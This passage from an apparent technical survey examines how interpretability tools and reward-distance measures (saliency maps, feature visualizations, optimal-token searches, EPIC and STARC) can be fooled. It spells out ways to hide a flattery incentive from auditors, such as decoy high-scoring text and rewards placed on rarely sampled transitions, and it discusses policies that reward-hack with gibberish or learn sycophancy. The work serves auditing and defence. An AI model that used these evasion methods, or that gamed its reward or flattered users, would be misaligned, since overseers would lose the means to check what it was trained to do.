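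The evidence is less encouraging when an attacker can retrain the network. Heo and colleagues found SmoothGrad much harder to fool than other saliency methods. Retraining VGG19 to produce convincing false SmoothGrad maps lowered its accuracy, with five guesses allowed per picture, by about 10 points, compared with about 1 point for the other methods. But when Noppel and colleagues trained their backdoor against SmoothGrad, it worked every time and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by only two or three points. The difference may be because Noppel and colleagues used far smaller pictures and most of their false maps had to appear only when the trigger was present.

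Smoothing also doesn't help in the two-feature example, because the gradient of 5x₃ is (0, 5) everywhere and averaging it over nearby inputs doesn't change it. Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data. In the example, the data lies on the line x₁ = x₃, and projecting either (5, 0) or (0, 5) onto that line gives (2.5, 2.5). Models that agree on the data then have the same map, so the bank can't disguise its model this way.

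The line isn't known for real data, so Anders and colleagues had to estimate the projection. For two datasets, they used each image's nearest neighbours. The images in a third, CIFAR-10, were too sparse for this, so they trained another network to learn the shape of the data, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked similar. They were also considerably harder to manipulate, even when the attacker knew about the projection.

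### Why rewards are different

For the bank, the projection gives a sensible answer. If taxes really are 40% of income for everyone, it makes no difference which of the two the model uses. A policy, however, can write responses in which agreement and politeness come apart:

| Response | Score under 5x₁ | Score under 5x₃ | Projected map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt agreement | 5 | 0 | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Polite correction | 0 | 5 | (2.5, 2.5) |

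Training on 5x₁ teaches a policy to agree with mistakes, while training on 5x₃ teaches it to be polite. The data don't determine which of these the reward model learned, but the difference will affect a policy that drifts away from the data. The projected map splits the credit evenly in both cases, which is wrong. It removes the part of the gradient that an attacker can manipulate, but that part also contains the difference between a harmful incentive and a harmless one.

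Is the raw gradient then the better guide? For these two formulas it is. If a developer retrained 5x₁ into 5x₃ to make the map look benign, the map would be true, because the incentive to flatter would be gone. Someone who wants to hide the incentive has to keep it while changing the gradient. Unfortunately, this is possible too. Consider

r = 5(3x₁² − 2x₁³) + 5x₃(1 − x₃)(1 − 2x₃).

In a real response, each feature is either 0 or 1. The x₁ term rises from 0 to 5 between those values but is flat at both ends. The x₃ term is zero at both ends but has a slope of 5 there. The reward model therefore gives 5 points for agreement and none for politeness, but its gradient is (0, 5) for every possible response, so the saliency map highlights only politeness.

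Scoring a single curt agreement would expose this trick. Integrated gradients would also expose it, since it follows the score from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and gives (5, 0). But integrated gradients isn't a general safeguard, because Anders and colleagues fooled both it and raw gradients with the same retrained image network.

The example is artificial, but language reward models have the same weakness. A response either contains a word or doesn't, while the gradient describes the effect of slightly changing the word's embedding, which usually produces an embedding that matches no word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that an attribution is faithful if it predicts what happens when someone changes the input in ways the model was trained to handle. Models generally aren't trained to handle slightly altered embeddings or text with missing words.

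### Saliency maps of learned rewards

Michaud and colleagues tested saliency maps on reward functions that nobody had tampered with. Besides the small grid described earlier, they trained reward functions for two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, to predict when the player scores a point. They blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. It changed most when they blurred the ball in Breakout, as one would hope, but in Seaquest it changed most when they blurred the score display.

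Seaquest updates its display at the moment the player earns a point, so the reward function only had to detect a change in the digits. Breakout updates its display one step later. Removing the display left the Breakout predictions unchanged and made the Seaquest predictions much noisier, as expected from the maps.

The maps were much less useful for predicting what a policy would learn. Without the display, a Seaquest policy trained on the noisy learned reward earned 540 points, 58% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned. With the display, it earned 712 points, or 41%. Removing the learned reward's main source of information therefore did not make the policy do worse relative to one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to saliency maps treating every change in output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by a large constant changes the map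 but not the best policy. Swapping the scores of the two best states may hardly affect the map, yet it can change the policy completely. They warned that their methods could give a false sense of security.

Their experiments also show that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses to test. Nobody had suspected that the Seaquest reward function was reading the score until the map suggested it, and a direct test could then confirm it. This is a reasonable use of saliency maps if the reward model was honestly trained, but a tampered model's map could send the investigator to the wrong part of the screen.

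### Gradients in language reward models

No one appears to have retrained a language reward model to falsify its gradient map, so the evidence about tampering comes from classifiers. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides some evidence about how far attributions can be trusted in untampered language reward models, based on two public ones, Skywork and ArmoRM. Instead of using gradients, it split each score exactly into contributions from 64 internal components, then swapped each component's activity between a good and a bad response to see how much the score moved.

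The components with large contributions were not the ones whose replacement had large effects. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one Skywork comparison, the three largest contributions came from the last three layers, and the three largest effects came from the first two. These averages rest on one pair of responses for each of three qualities, so the exact figures are unreliable. The two measures also capture different things, because later parts of a network can compensate for a missing component. Still, a reader who assumed that components with large contributions also had large causal effects would have been badly misled here.

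Gradients are now also used in training to divide reward among tokens. Reinforcement learning often gives every token in a response the same credit, although some tokens matter more than others. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a language model as a judge, multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the judge's decision, and divides the reward accordingly. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) defines a token's share as the drop in reward when a blank token replaces it, and uses gradients to approximate that drop.

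*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model's gradient to set how strongly the policy learns from each token. If a response scored better than others for the same prompt, training reinforces all its tokens, but it puts more weight on those whose reinforcement should raise the reward most, according to the gradient. The weights average 1, so the response as a whole counts as much as it would with equal weighting. In four settings, using Qwen and Llama policies, this method beat equal weighting on the reward model's score and on three outside benchmarks. The results also depended on matching the weights to the right tokens. This is decent evidence that the gradients of a reward model that hasn't been trained to mislead contain information about which words matter.

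A false gradient could also make training credit the wrong words, as false LIME and SHAP scores could. With the formula above, the extra weight would go to the polite words of a flattering answer. Hu and colleagues prove that their weights increase the predicted gain in reward, but the prediction comes from the same gradient, so the proof offers no protection if that gradient is false.

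## Feature visualizations made to show unrelated images

People use feature visualization to see what a part of a network responds to in general. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) modified image networks so that their feature visualizations showed the Mona Lisa or other unrelated pictures, while the networks classified photographs almost exactly as before.

### How feature visualization works

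A unit is a small part of a network that computes a number, its activation, from the input. To visualize a unit, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction raises the activation. After a few hundred steps, it has an approximate answer to

x* = argmax f(x),

where f(x) is the activation for image x, and argmax means the input that makes f as large as possible. If x* is full of feathers, people conclude that the unit detects feathers.

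In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described what became the standard version of the technique. It is useful mainly because it might separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely coincides with the cause. If the photographs that activate a unit most all show cows on grass, they don't reveal whether the unit detects cows or grass, but an image optimized to activate the unit might. They also warn that a genuine example can mislead by showing only one "facet" of what a unit responds to.

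### Separate routes for photographs and optimized images

Geirhos and colleagues' first method combines two existing units, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts, into a new one:

A(x) = F(x) if x looks like a photograph, and D(x) otherwise.

The new unit detects feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. Slack and colleagues' biased classifier similarly behaved differently on real inputs and probes. Telling the two apart is even easier here, because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything resembling a photograph. The detector classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly, and did equally well when the researchers turned off the random shifts and rotations that the search normally uses.

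They did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They could then shuffle the visualizations among the categories or replace them with any picture. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, because the detector occasionally misclassified a photograph as an optimized image.

Their other method needs no detector. It relies on the search driving activations far higher than photographs do. If no photograph pushes a unit above 10, for example, an added component that switches on only above 10 will never affect the network's response to a photograph. Once the search passes 10, the added component determines the picture. Geirhos and colleagues used this to give all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy. A network trained to resist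 adversarial images was slightly harder to manipulate, because some photographs activated its units more than the optimized images did. The researchers had to lower the threshold, which reduced accuracy by 0.14 points.

An auditor who knows about these tricks could probably catch them, because the added parts are visible in the network and a search that stops at moderate activations might never trigger the silent component. But *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) steered visualizations toward a chosen image by only retraining the network, which adds no parts for an auditor to find. The retraining changes a unit's response mainly in the region the search passes through, and creates a "landing zone" around the chosen image where the search settles.

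### Manipulating photographs and circuits too

Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, found a way to change both a unit's optimized image and the real photographs that excite it most, so the sensible precaution of checking both can fail. They retrained AlexNet, an older image network, so that anything close to two chosen photographs would strongly excite every unit in a layer. Most of the units ended up with the same top photographs and similar optimized images. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 56.0% when they targeted the fifth layer and to 55.7% when they targeted the fourth.

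The result for the fifth layer is more worrying because the new visualizations were misleading about units that had changed little. Those units still ranked photographs in much the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.75. In the fourth layer the correlation was −0.28, so the units had probably changed what they detect, and their new visualizations may have been partly right.

Nanfack and colleagues then looked at circuits, small groups of connected units that together compute something, such as whether an image contains a curve. To find the circuit behind a unit, they ranked the network's connections by their importance to that unit and kept only the highest-ranked ones. At first, the manipulation had limited effect on circuits. One circuit's final unit had a new visualization, but at least half of the important units in each earlier layer remained. When the researchers kept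 only 30% of the parameters, the original visualization came back.

They therefore trained the network against the circuit method, penalizing the network whenever the originally important connections still ranked highest. The resulting circuits consisted mostly of different units and looked just as plausible, while each circuit's final unit behaved much as before. The attack worked best on one circuit at a time and was less successful on several at once unless the network lost accuracy.

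### Visualizations of networks that nobody has manipulated

These attacks require someone who wants to deceive, but Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. If a visualization of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured how similar the activations were in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is that between photographs of different categories.

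The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, the network processed a picture optimized to look like a cat no more like a photograph of a cat than like a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose in the last third, but some of that rise was unavoidable because the search was designed to excite a unit in the last layer.

Optimized images are unusual, but that alone doesn't explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from categories the network hadn't been trained on. Except in the last few layers, the network processed two such photographs of the same category much more similarly than a visualization and a photograph of the same category.

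They conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. That may be slightly too strong, since their test covered one network and ten categories. In earlier experiments they cite, people shown a unit's visualizations did better than chance at picking which of two photographs activated it more. However, real photographs helped them more, and the choice was easy because one photograph activated the unit strongly and the other hardly at all. A visualization that passed their test could still mislead people, for example by showing a realistic cow on grass for a unit that detects only grass.

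### A theorem about maximums

A better search wouldn't solve the problem in general, because knowing where a function is highest reveals little about the rest of it. Geirhos and colleagues proved a version of this for functions that give every input a value between 0 and 1. They assumed a perfect visualization, which shows exactly which inputs have the highest and lowest values, and what those values are.

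Someone with this information can always guess halfway between the two values, and will never be wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2.

The theorem says that no cleverer rule is guaranteed to do better for neural networks. Whatever the rule and whatever the visualization, some network has that visualization and gives an input for which the rule is wrong by at least this much. Stronger assumptions about the function help surprisingly little:

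| What the user knows about the function | Can they predict its values? | Can they tell whether a value is nearer the top or the bottom? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It never changes direction (monotonic) | No | No |
| It is convex, or bowl-shaped | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
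| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The proof rules out a guarantee, but a particular guess may still be right. Its counterexamples are simple functions, but it is not known how often ordinary training produces anything like them. Tentative evidence suggests that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units, people did somewhat better on those whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the search.

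The Great Wall example shows what the theorem means for rewards. Compare the earlier reward model, which adds 1.7 points for agreement and 0.3 for politeness, with one that does the reverse:

| Response | Mainly rewards agreement | Mainly rewards politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Polite agreement | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Curt agreement | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Polite correction | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Curt correction | 0.1 | 0.1 |

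The two models have the same best and worst responses, with the same scores. A reviewer who saw only those couldn't tell whether the model would score a curt, flattering response higher than a polite, critical one.

### The highest-scoring text

For a reward model, the counterpart of a feature visualization is the text that it scores highest. If the answer is a single token, a computer can find the highest-scoring one by scoring every token in the vocabulary. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten public reward models, which have vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, using the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

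One small reward model ranked "LOVE" first, and another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. Part of this difference probably comes from the language models they were built on, Gemma for the first and Llama for the second. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that Gemma-based reward models favor words about connection, that Llama-based ones favor words about individual agency, and that more preference data reduces the gap.

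A complete ranking is much more informative than a maximum because it also shows which answers a model scores lowest. Christian and colleagues found words for minority groups near the bottom of both small models' lists, such as "homosexuals" in the Llama-based one. They suspect such words appear disproportionately in rejected training examples.

Longer answers require a search, since the smaller vocabulary alone allows 16 billion two-token answers. Christian and colleagues adapted a method that swaps tokens using the reward model's gradient. When they asked the Gemma-based model for the worst thing ever, one of the best answers they found opened with "PHD HERE" and ended "This famous response WINS!" The answer isn't grammatical, but it suggests that the model might reward claims of authority. Researchers could test this on normal answers.

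The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found in April 2026 contains no such hint. On one reward model, all 800 answers from their more successful method outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the method produced repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. The reward model gave this 43.75 points, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story. On a second reward model, the gibberish averaged 14.8 or 16.9 points, depending on the method, compared with 8.1 for GPT-5's answers.

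A reader couldn't tell from the words what the reward model was responding to. This text, read like a feature visualization, might suggest that the model rewards programming terms, but the other method found different text that also scored highly. Fragments of that text scored much lower on their own. The first 1,792 tokens of that method's answers averaged about 7 points, while the full 2,048 averaged more than 30.

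### Could a policy learn to write it?

A strange image that strongly activates a classifier's unit may never matter outside an experiment, but training a policy against a reward model is itself a search for high-scoring text. A policy that found high-scoring gibberish would be rewarded for writing it.

Policies do sometimes end up in such places. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions policies that repeat rare tokens to exploit quirks in the reward model. Manning's *Regularization*, a textbook chapter on preventing this, lists repeated text, switching languages and excessive special characters. These sound a lot like what Zhang and colleagues found.

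The main obstacle is the KL penalty, which makes improbable text expensive. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, calculated the price for one example. They searched for text that a reward model called Starling scores highly, and found that the best result had a log probability of about −1,340 under the chatbot Llama 2. If a policy wrote this text a fraction α of the time and otherwise behaved like the chatbot, its KL divergence would be about

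α(log α + 1,340).

With α = 1%, that comes to 13.35, a very large departure for a policy that behaves normally 99% of the time. The average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points, and a policy could gain far more for the same penalty by choosing better ordinary answers.

But Kwa and colleagues also proved that the KL penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large undeserved score falls more slowly than exponentially as the score grows. If some text scores at least t points, a policy that writes it with probability c/t gains about c points on average, so as t grows, the policy can write such text less often for the same gain. With heavy tails, the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy then shrinks toward zero, so it can get an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the starting policy. If the errors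 are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, a weaker penalty leads to better answers.

The scores of ordinary chatbot text looked light-tailed in their tests, which is reassuring. But they tested only two fairly small reward models, and they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish beat good answers by a much wider margin, but they didn't measure how likely an ordinary policy would be to write it. The danger is presumably greatest when a developer uses a weak KL penalty or none.

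### Searching for text that a policy would write

So the highest-scoring text does reveal a real incentive, but often one that a policy will never discover. It says little about the incentives in ordinary text, where flattery would matter. A more useful search would take the policy's starting habits into account. In the ideal formula for RLHF, the trained policy's most likely response is the one that maximizes

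log π_base(y | x) + β r(x, y).

The first term is the response's log probability before training. Maximizing this sum therefore predicts which response training would make most common, rather than finding the one the reward model would score highest.

Suppose that the flattering Great Wall answer has an initial probability of 20% and a score of 2.1, while a gibberish answer has a log probability of −1,340 and a score of 43.8. Gibberish wins on score alone. With the first term included, flattery wins until β reaches about 32, far above the values of 1 and 2 in the earlier example. This shows how a search for the highest score could miss the incentive that matters, though the exact threshold isn't meaningful because the numbers come from different models and an invented example.

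Someone who wanted to hide a reward for flattery could make the reward model give an even higher score to some bizarre but harmless text, such as a long string of thank-yous. An auditor searching for the highest-scoring text would find the thank-yous and stop. The KL penalty would keep the policy from ever writing them, so the policy would still learn to flatter. No one seems to have published such an attack on a reward model, but the retrained image networks suggest it may be feasible.

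Including the first term makes the decoy harder to plant, because the decoy would have to be something the policy is reasonably likely to write. Training would then probably find it too, which would weaken the incentive to flatter. But even this search returns only one best response. In the Great Wall example, that could be the polite agreement whether the reward model rewards politeness or agreement.

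## Canonical forms of a reward function and what they can miss

An auditor can compare a whole reward function with one that people already trust, instead of searching for one best response. Comparing the raw numbers works poorly because reward functions that look quite different can lead to exactly the same behaviour. Researchers therefore convert each function to its canonical form, a standard version shared by all equivalent functions, and then measure the distance between the two forms.

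Comparing reward functions in canonical form reliably exposes one way of disguising them, which is to move rewards around without changing the behavior they encourage. The comparison can still miss a large reward in situations it rarely covers, or a reward that matters only once the environment changes.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

The simplest harmless change is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling all the rewards doubles every policy's return, so the best policy stays the same.

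Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. Entering a state adds γΦ of that state, and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ, which discounting reduces to the same amount. Everything in the middle of a path therefore cancels, and after T steps the total added is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first part shrinks as T grows, and is zero if the task ends in a state with a potential of 0. The second part depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding anything other than potential shaping changes the best policies for some reward and some environment.

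Shaping could still fool someone who reads the rewards directly. Suppose a chatbot greets the user, asks a question, and then either agrees with the user's mistake or corrects it. The original reward gives 2 points for agreeing. With γ = 0.9, someone applies a potential of 1.8 after the greeting, 2 after the question and 0 at the start and end:

| What the chatbot does | Original reward | Shaped reward |
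|---|---|---|
| Greets the user | 0 | 1.62 |
| Asks a question | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with the mistake | 2 | 0 |
| Corrects the mistake | 0 | −2 |

Both versions give a return of 1.62 to a chatbot that agrees and 0 to one that corrects. But a reviewer who looked at how the shaped reward scores a flattering conversation would find points for the greeting and none for the flattery.

Successor redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state while keeping the average for each action the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 could become 1 and 3. The policy chooses the action but not the outcome, so its expected return stays at 2. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on a proof that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and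 successor redistribution turns one into the other.

### How EPIC cancels shaping

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently from distributions the auditor chooses, and E is the average over them. The formula adjusts each reward by the average reward for leaving s′ and the average reward for leaving s. The last term centres the result.

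To check that shaping disappears, let m be the average potential. Shaping changes the four terms as follows:

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Average of γR(s′, A, S′) | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| Average of −R(s, A, S′) | Φ(s) − γm |
| Average of −γR(S, A, S′) | γm − γ²m |

The right-hand column adds up to zero for every potential, so the two versions of the chatbot's reward have the same canonical form. Disguises that rely on shaping alone therefore fail completely, and the auditor doesn't need to know or guess which potential someone used.

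Other methods use this freedom to choose a simple equivalent reward and draw it, but EPIC produces a single number. It takes transitions from a coverage distribution, calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on them, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Scaling a reward doesn't change the distance because it doesn't affect the correlation.

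Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with a three-by-three grid. The distance between a sparse reward function and a dense one is 0, because the dense one is a scaled and shaped version of the sparse one. Two others, called Path and Cliff, lead to the same best route if every move works as intended. Their distance is 0.27, because an agent that might slip should take a safer route under Cliff. Watching trained policies in a grid without slipping would not reveal this difference.

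### A large reward on a rare transition

A small EPIC distance comes with a guarantee about regret, the true reward lost by following a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward function. Gleave and colleagues proved that

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

Here R is the true reward, ‖R‖₂ is its root-mean-square size on the coverage distribution, and D is the EPIC distance. The constant K must be large enough that, at every time step, both optimal policies make each transition with at most K times its probability under the coverage distribution. For example, if a transition has probability 1% under the coverage distribution and one of the policies makes it with probability 50% at some time step, K is at least 50.

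For example, a benign reward might already be in canonical form, with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and values between −3 and 3. Someone then adds 100 points for one transition that the policy can repeat forever, such as giving the user the same compliment again. The coverage distribution gives this transition a probability of 10⁻⁶.

The addition raises the variance by only 100² × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01. If it is otherwise unrelated to the benign reward, the correlation is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, and the EPIC distance is about 0.05, so the two rewards look nearly the same. Yet a policy trained on the altered reward would repeat the compliment for as long as it could, since nothing else gives a reward above about 3 points a step.

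The bound still holds, but it is useless. The policy spends nearly all its time on a transition with a coverage probability of 10⁻⁶, so K is about 10⁶. With γ = 0.99, the formula allows a regret of up to 16 × 10⁶ × 0.05 × 100, or 80 million points. True returns range from −300 to 300, so the regret can't exceed 600 points.

The hidden reward could be much smaller. Five points per repetition would still beat every benign alternative, and the distance would fall to about 0.0025.

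Canonicalizing does little to expose the added reward. Suppose the compliment leaves the conversation in the same state, and that this state and the compliment each have a probability of 1%. Under Gleave and colleagues' formula for the effect of one transition, adding 100 points to the compliment's reward shifts the adjustment to any other reward by at most about 0.01.

In practice, an auditor would estimate the distance from a sample. Gleave and colleagues compared rewards on 32,768 transitions at a time, and a sample of that size would include the compliment about 3% of the time. But their method also calculates the averages in the canonical form by pairing each transition with 32,768 other samples, which means scoring about a billion combinations. The compliment would appear in roughly 1,000 of them on average, so an auditor who looked at the largest score as well as the averages would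 probably find it. This simple check seems worth adding, although it would fail if the hidden reward were in a state that the samples never reached.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward of this kind themselves. In their maze, a simulated point has to travel around a wall to a goal. Their reward, called Mirage, matches the true reward almost everywhere but is higher near a distant "mirage" state than at the goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward using the movements of a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switched between the two. They also trained new policies on each reward and measured their true return, where values closer to zero are better. Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2.

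| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from an expert's behaviour | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distance was a good guide for the three learned rewards. It ranked them in the same order with every coverage distribution, and the two closest to the true reward trained much better policies than the third. But when the coverage distribution came from random or expert movements, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any of them, even though it trained the worst policy in the table. The expert almost never went near the mirage, so the distance estimated from its movements was no larger than the estimate for the true reward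 compared with itself.

The mixture exposed Mirage because it often got around the wall and then wandered away from the goal. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. This is good advice, but someone who knew which mixture the auditor planned to use could put the misleading reward on transitions it doesn't cover. They also point out that any method that tests a reward from the outside, including training a policy on it, provides information only about the transitions it visits.

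### What STARC adds

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC removes too little and measures regret against the wrong yardstick. Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. One of its canonical forms is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is now a state that action a really leads to, with its real probability. V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, for example one that acts at random. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the shaping in R. Taking the average over next states removes successor redistribution as well.

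The result is how much better or worse each action does than the fixed policy usually does. In the three-step conversation, suppose the fixed policy agrees with the mistake half the time. The original reward and the shaped one then have the same canonical form: 0 for the greeting, 0 for the question, +1 for agreeing and −1 for correcting. In this example, the canonical form is a better explanation than either reward because it shows the incentive to flatter at the step where the chatbot chooses.

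To get a distance, STARC divides each canonical reward by its overall size and measures how far apart the two results are. Skalse and colleagues proved that every distance in the family is sound and complete. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small loss. If the learned reward R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where J₁ is a policy's expected return under the true reward R₁, and U is a constant for the environment that doesn't depend on the rewards. The bracket contains the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so the loss is measured against what a policy could gain or lose in total. Completeness is the reverse guarantee. If the distance is large, there are two policies for which following R₂ would lose at least a certain share of that range.

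EPIC isn't sound in this sense. Suppose a simulated user buys something after 1% of messages, whatever the chatbot writes. One reward function gives 0.1 points for correcting a mistake and −0.1 for agreeing with it, and another does the reverse. Both also give 99 points for a purchase and −1 otherwise. The purchase part averages zero whatever the chatbot writes, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, but its variance is 99. If the coverage distribution has equal numbers of corrections and agreements, the part that rewards one or the other has a variance of only 0.01. The correlation between the two reward functions is then 0.9998 and their EPIC distance is about 0.01, even though the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

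EPIC's regret bound still holds in this example. It allows a loss of about 3.2 points per step. The actual loss is 0.2, which is the most any policy could lose, so the bound provides no reassurance. STARC removes the purchase part and gives the two rewards the maximum distance. Exploiting EPIC's weakness would be difficult for someone who only submits a reward model, because the auditor's reference must contain the same irrelevant part. The same problem could arise by accident if the reference reward depends heavily on luck.

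EPIC isn't complete either. For example, suppose a button leads to one of two rooms, and a reward function gives 1 for the first room and 0.5 for the second. Another reward function swaps these values. Nothing else earns a reward, so pressing the button is better under both functions, whatever the chances of reaching each room. The two functions rank all policies identically, but their EPIC distance is greater than zero.

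Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues had already tried to improve on EPIC in 2022 with DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. Its canonical form is

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. This mostly avoids asking for the reward of impossible transitions, but a jump from S′ to S″ may still be impossible. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that every policy visits in the same fixed order. Two rewards are zero for every move that can happen and differ only for moves that can't, yet their DARD distance is greater than zero. They also note that DARD has no known regret bound.

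STARC's soundness gives some protection against the repeated compliment. An exact calculation can count every state-action pair equally, so an attacker can't shrink the distance by choosing a transition that the auditor rarely visits. But the constant U can be large. In an environment with a million state-action pairs, a single pair has about the same weight as it did at a coverage probability of 10⁻⁶, so a hidden reward of 5 points would again produce a distance of roughly 0.0025. If repeating the compliment lost half of the available return, U would have to be at least about 200.

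Exact calculations are also impractical in large environments, so Skalse and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate V and sampling transitions for the rest. If the sample doesn't include the compliment, the estimated distance is the same as it would be for the benign reward. The theorem applies to the true distance, which the auditor doesn't know.

### Rewards that change with the environment

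Successor redistribution is harmless only while the probabilities of the outcomes stay the same. Suppose someone takes a benign reward and makes one addition. When the chatbot agrees with a user's mistake, it gets 99 more points if the user then buys something and 1 fewer if not. The auditor's simulated users buy 1% of the time, so the addition averages

0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0.

STARC's canonical form averages over the user's reactions, so the addition vanishes and the exact distance from the benign reward is 0. The addition would have no effect on training with the simulated users. But if real users bought something half the time, agreeing with their mistakes would earn an average of 49 extra points, and training would strongly encourage such agreement.

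The change in behaviour could be much smaller. If 2% of users bought something, the average would be 1 point. An attacker could raise the average to 50 points by making both hidden rewards 50 times larger, and the STARC distance for the simulated users would still be 0.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for any two environments that differ in what even one action leads to, some reward functions are equivalent in the first and as far apart as possible in the second. Their example is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right may also drift up or down. Two reward functions both give an average of 1 point for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left. Without the slipping, one still rewards going right, but the other rewards going left.

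This can happen without tampering. Skalse and Abate study software that infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. The software can't determine from behaviour in the slippery grid which of the two rewards the person has, so it might learn the wrong one.

The same applies to the discount factor. Suppose a reward gives a chatbot 90 extra points for starting a detour into flattery and takes away 100 on the next step. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, and the change is ordinary potential shaping. With γ = 0.8, it is worth 10 points. An auditor can avoid this problem by using the training run's discount factor, and should probably insist on knowing it.

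Changes in how users react are harder to handle. Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating the distance using the probabilities of the environment where the reward will be used. Few developers know how users will react to a chatbot that hasn't been trained yet, but they could repeat the calculation for several plausible guesses about those reactions.

They could also calculate EPIC, which doesn't average over outcomes. In the purchase example, if half the covered transitions are agreements and the benign reward has a standard deviation of 1, the EPIC distance is about 0.66. EPIC's sensitivity to redistribution, which makes it incomplete, is useful here. It will also cause false alarms, but an auditor who finds a large EPIC distance and a STARC distance of 0 at least knows to check what would happen if the outcome probabilities changed.

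### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of measuring distance in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions and calculated how closely each distance tracked the regret between optimal policies:

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC | 0.856 |

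All three used the same measure of size and difference, so the comparison is fair. STARC's advantage is moderate, and other choices mattered too. EPIC's canonical form reached 0.830 when the measure gave more weight to likely transitions, and an especially poor combination reduced it to 0.052. The researchers generated the reward functions at random, and many pairs were partway between two random ones. A good average on such pairs is weak evidence about a reward designed to have a small distance and a large regret.

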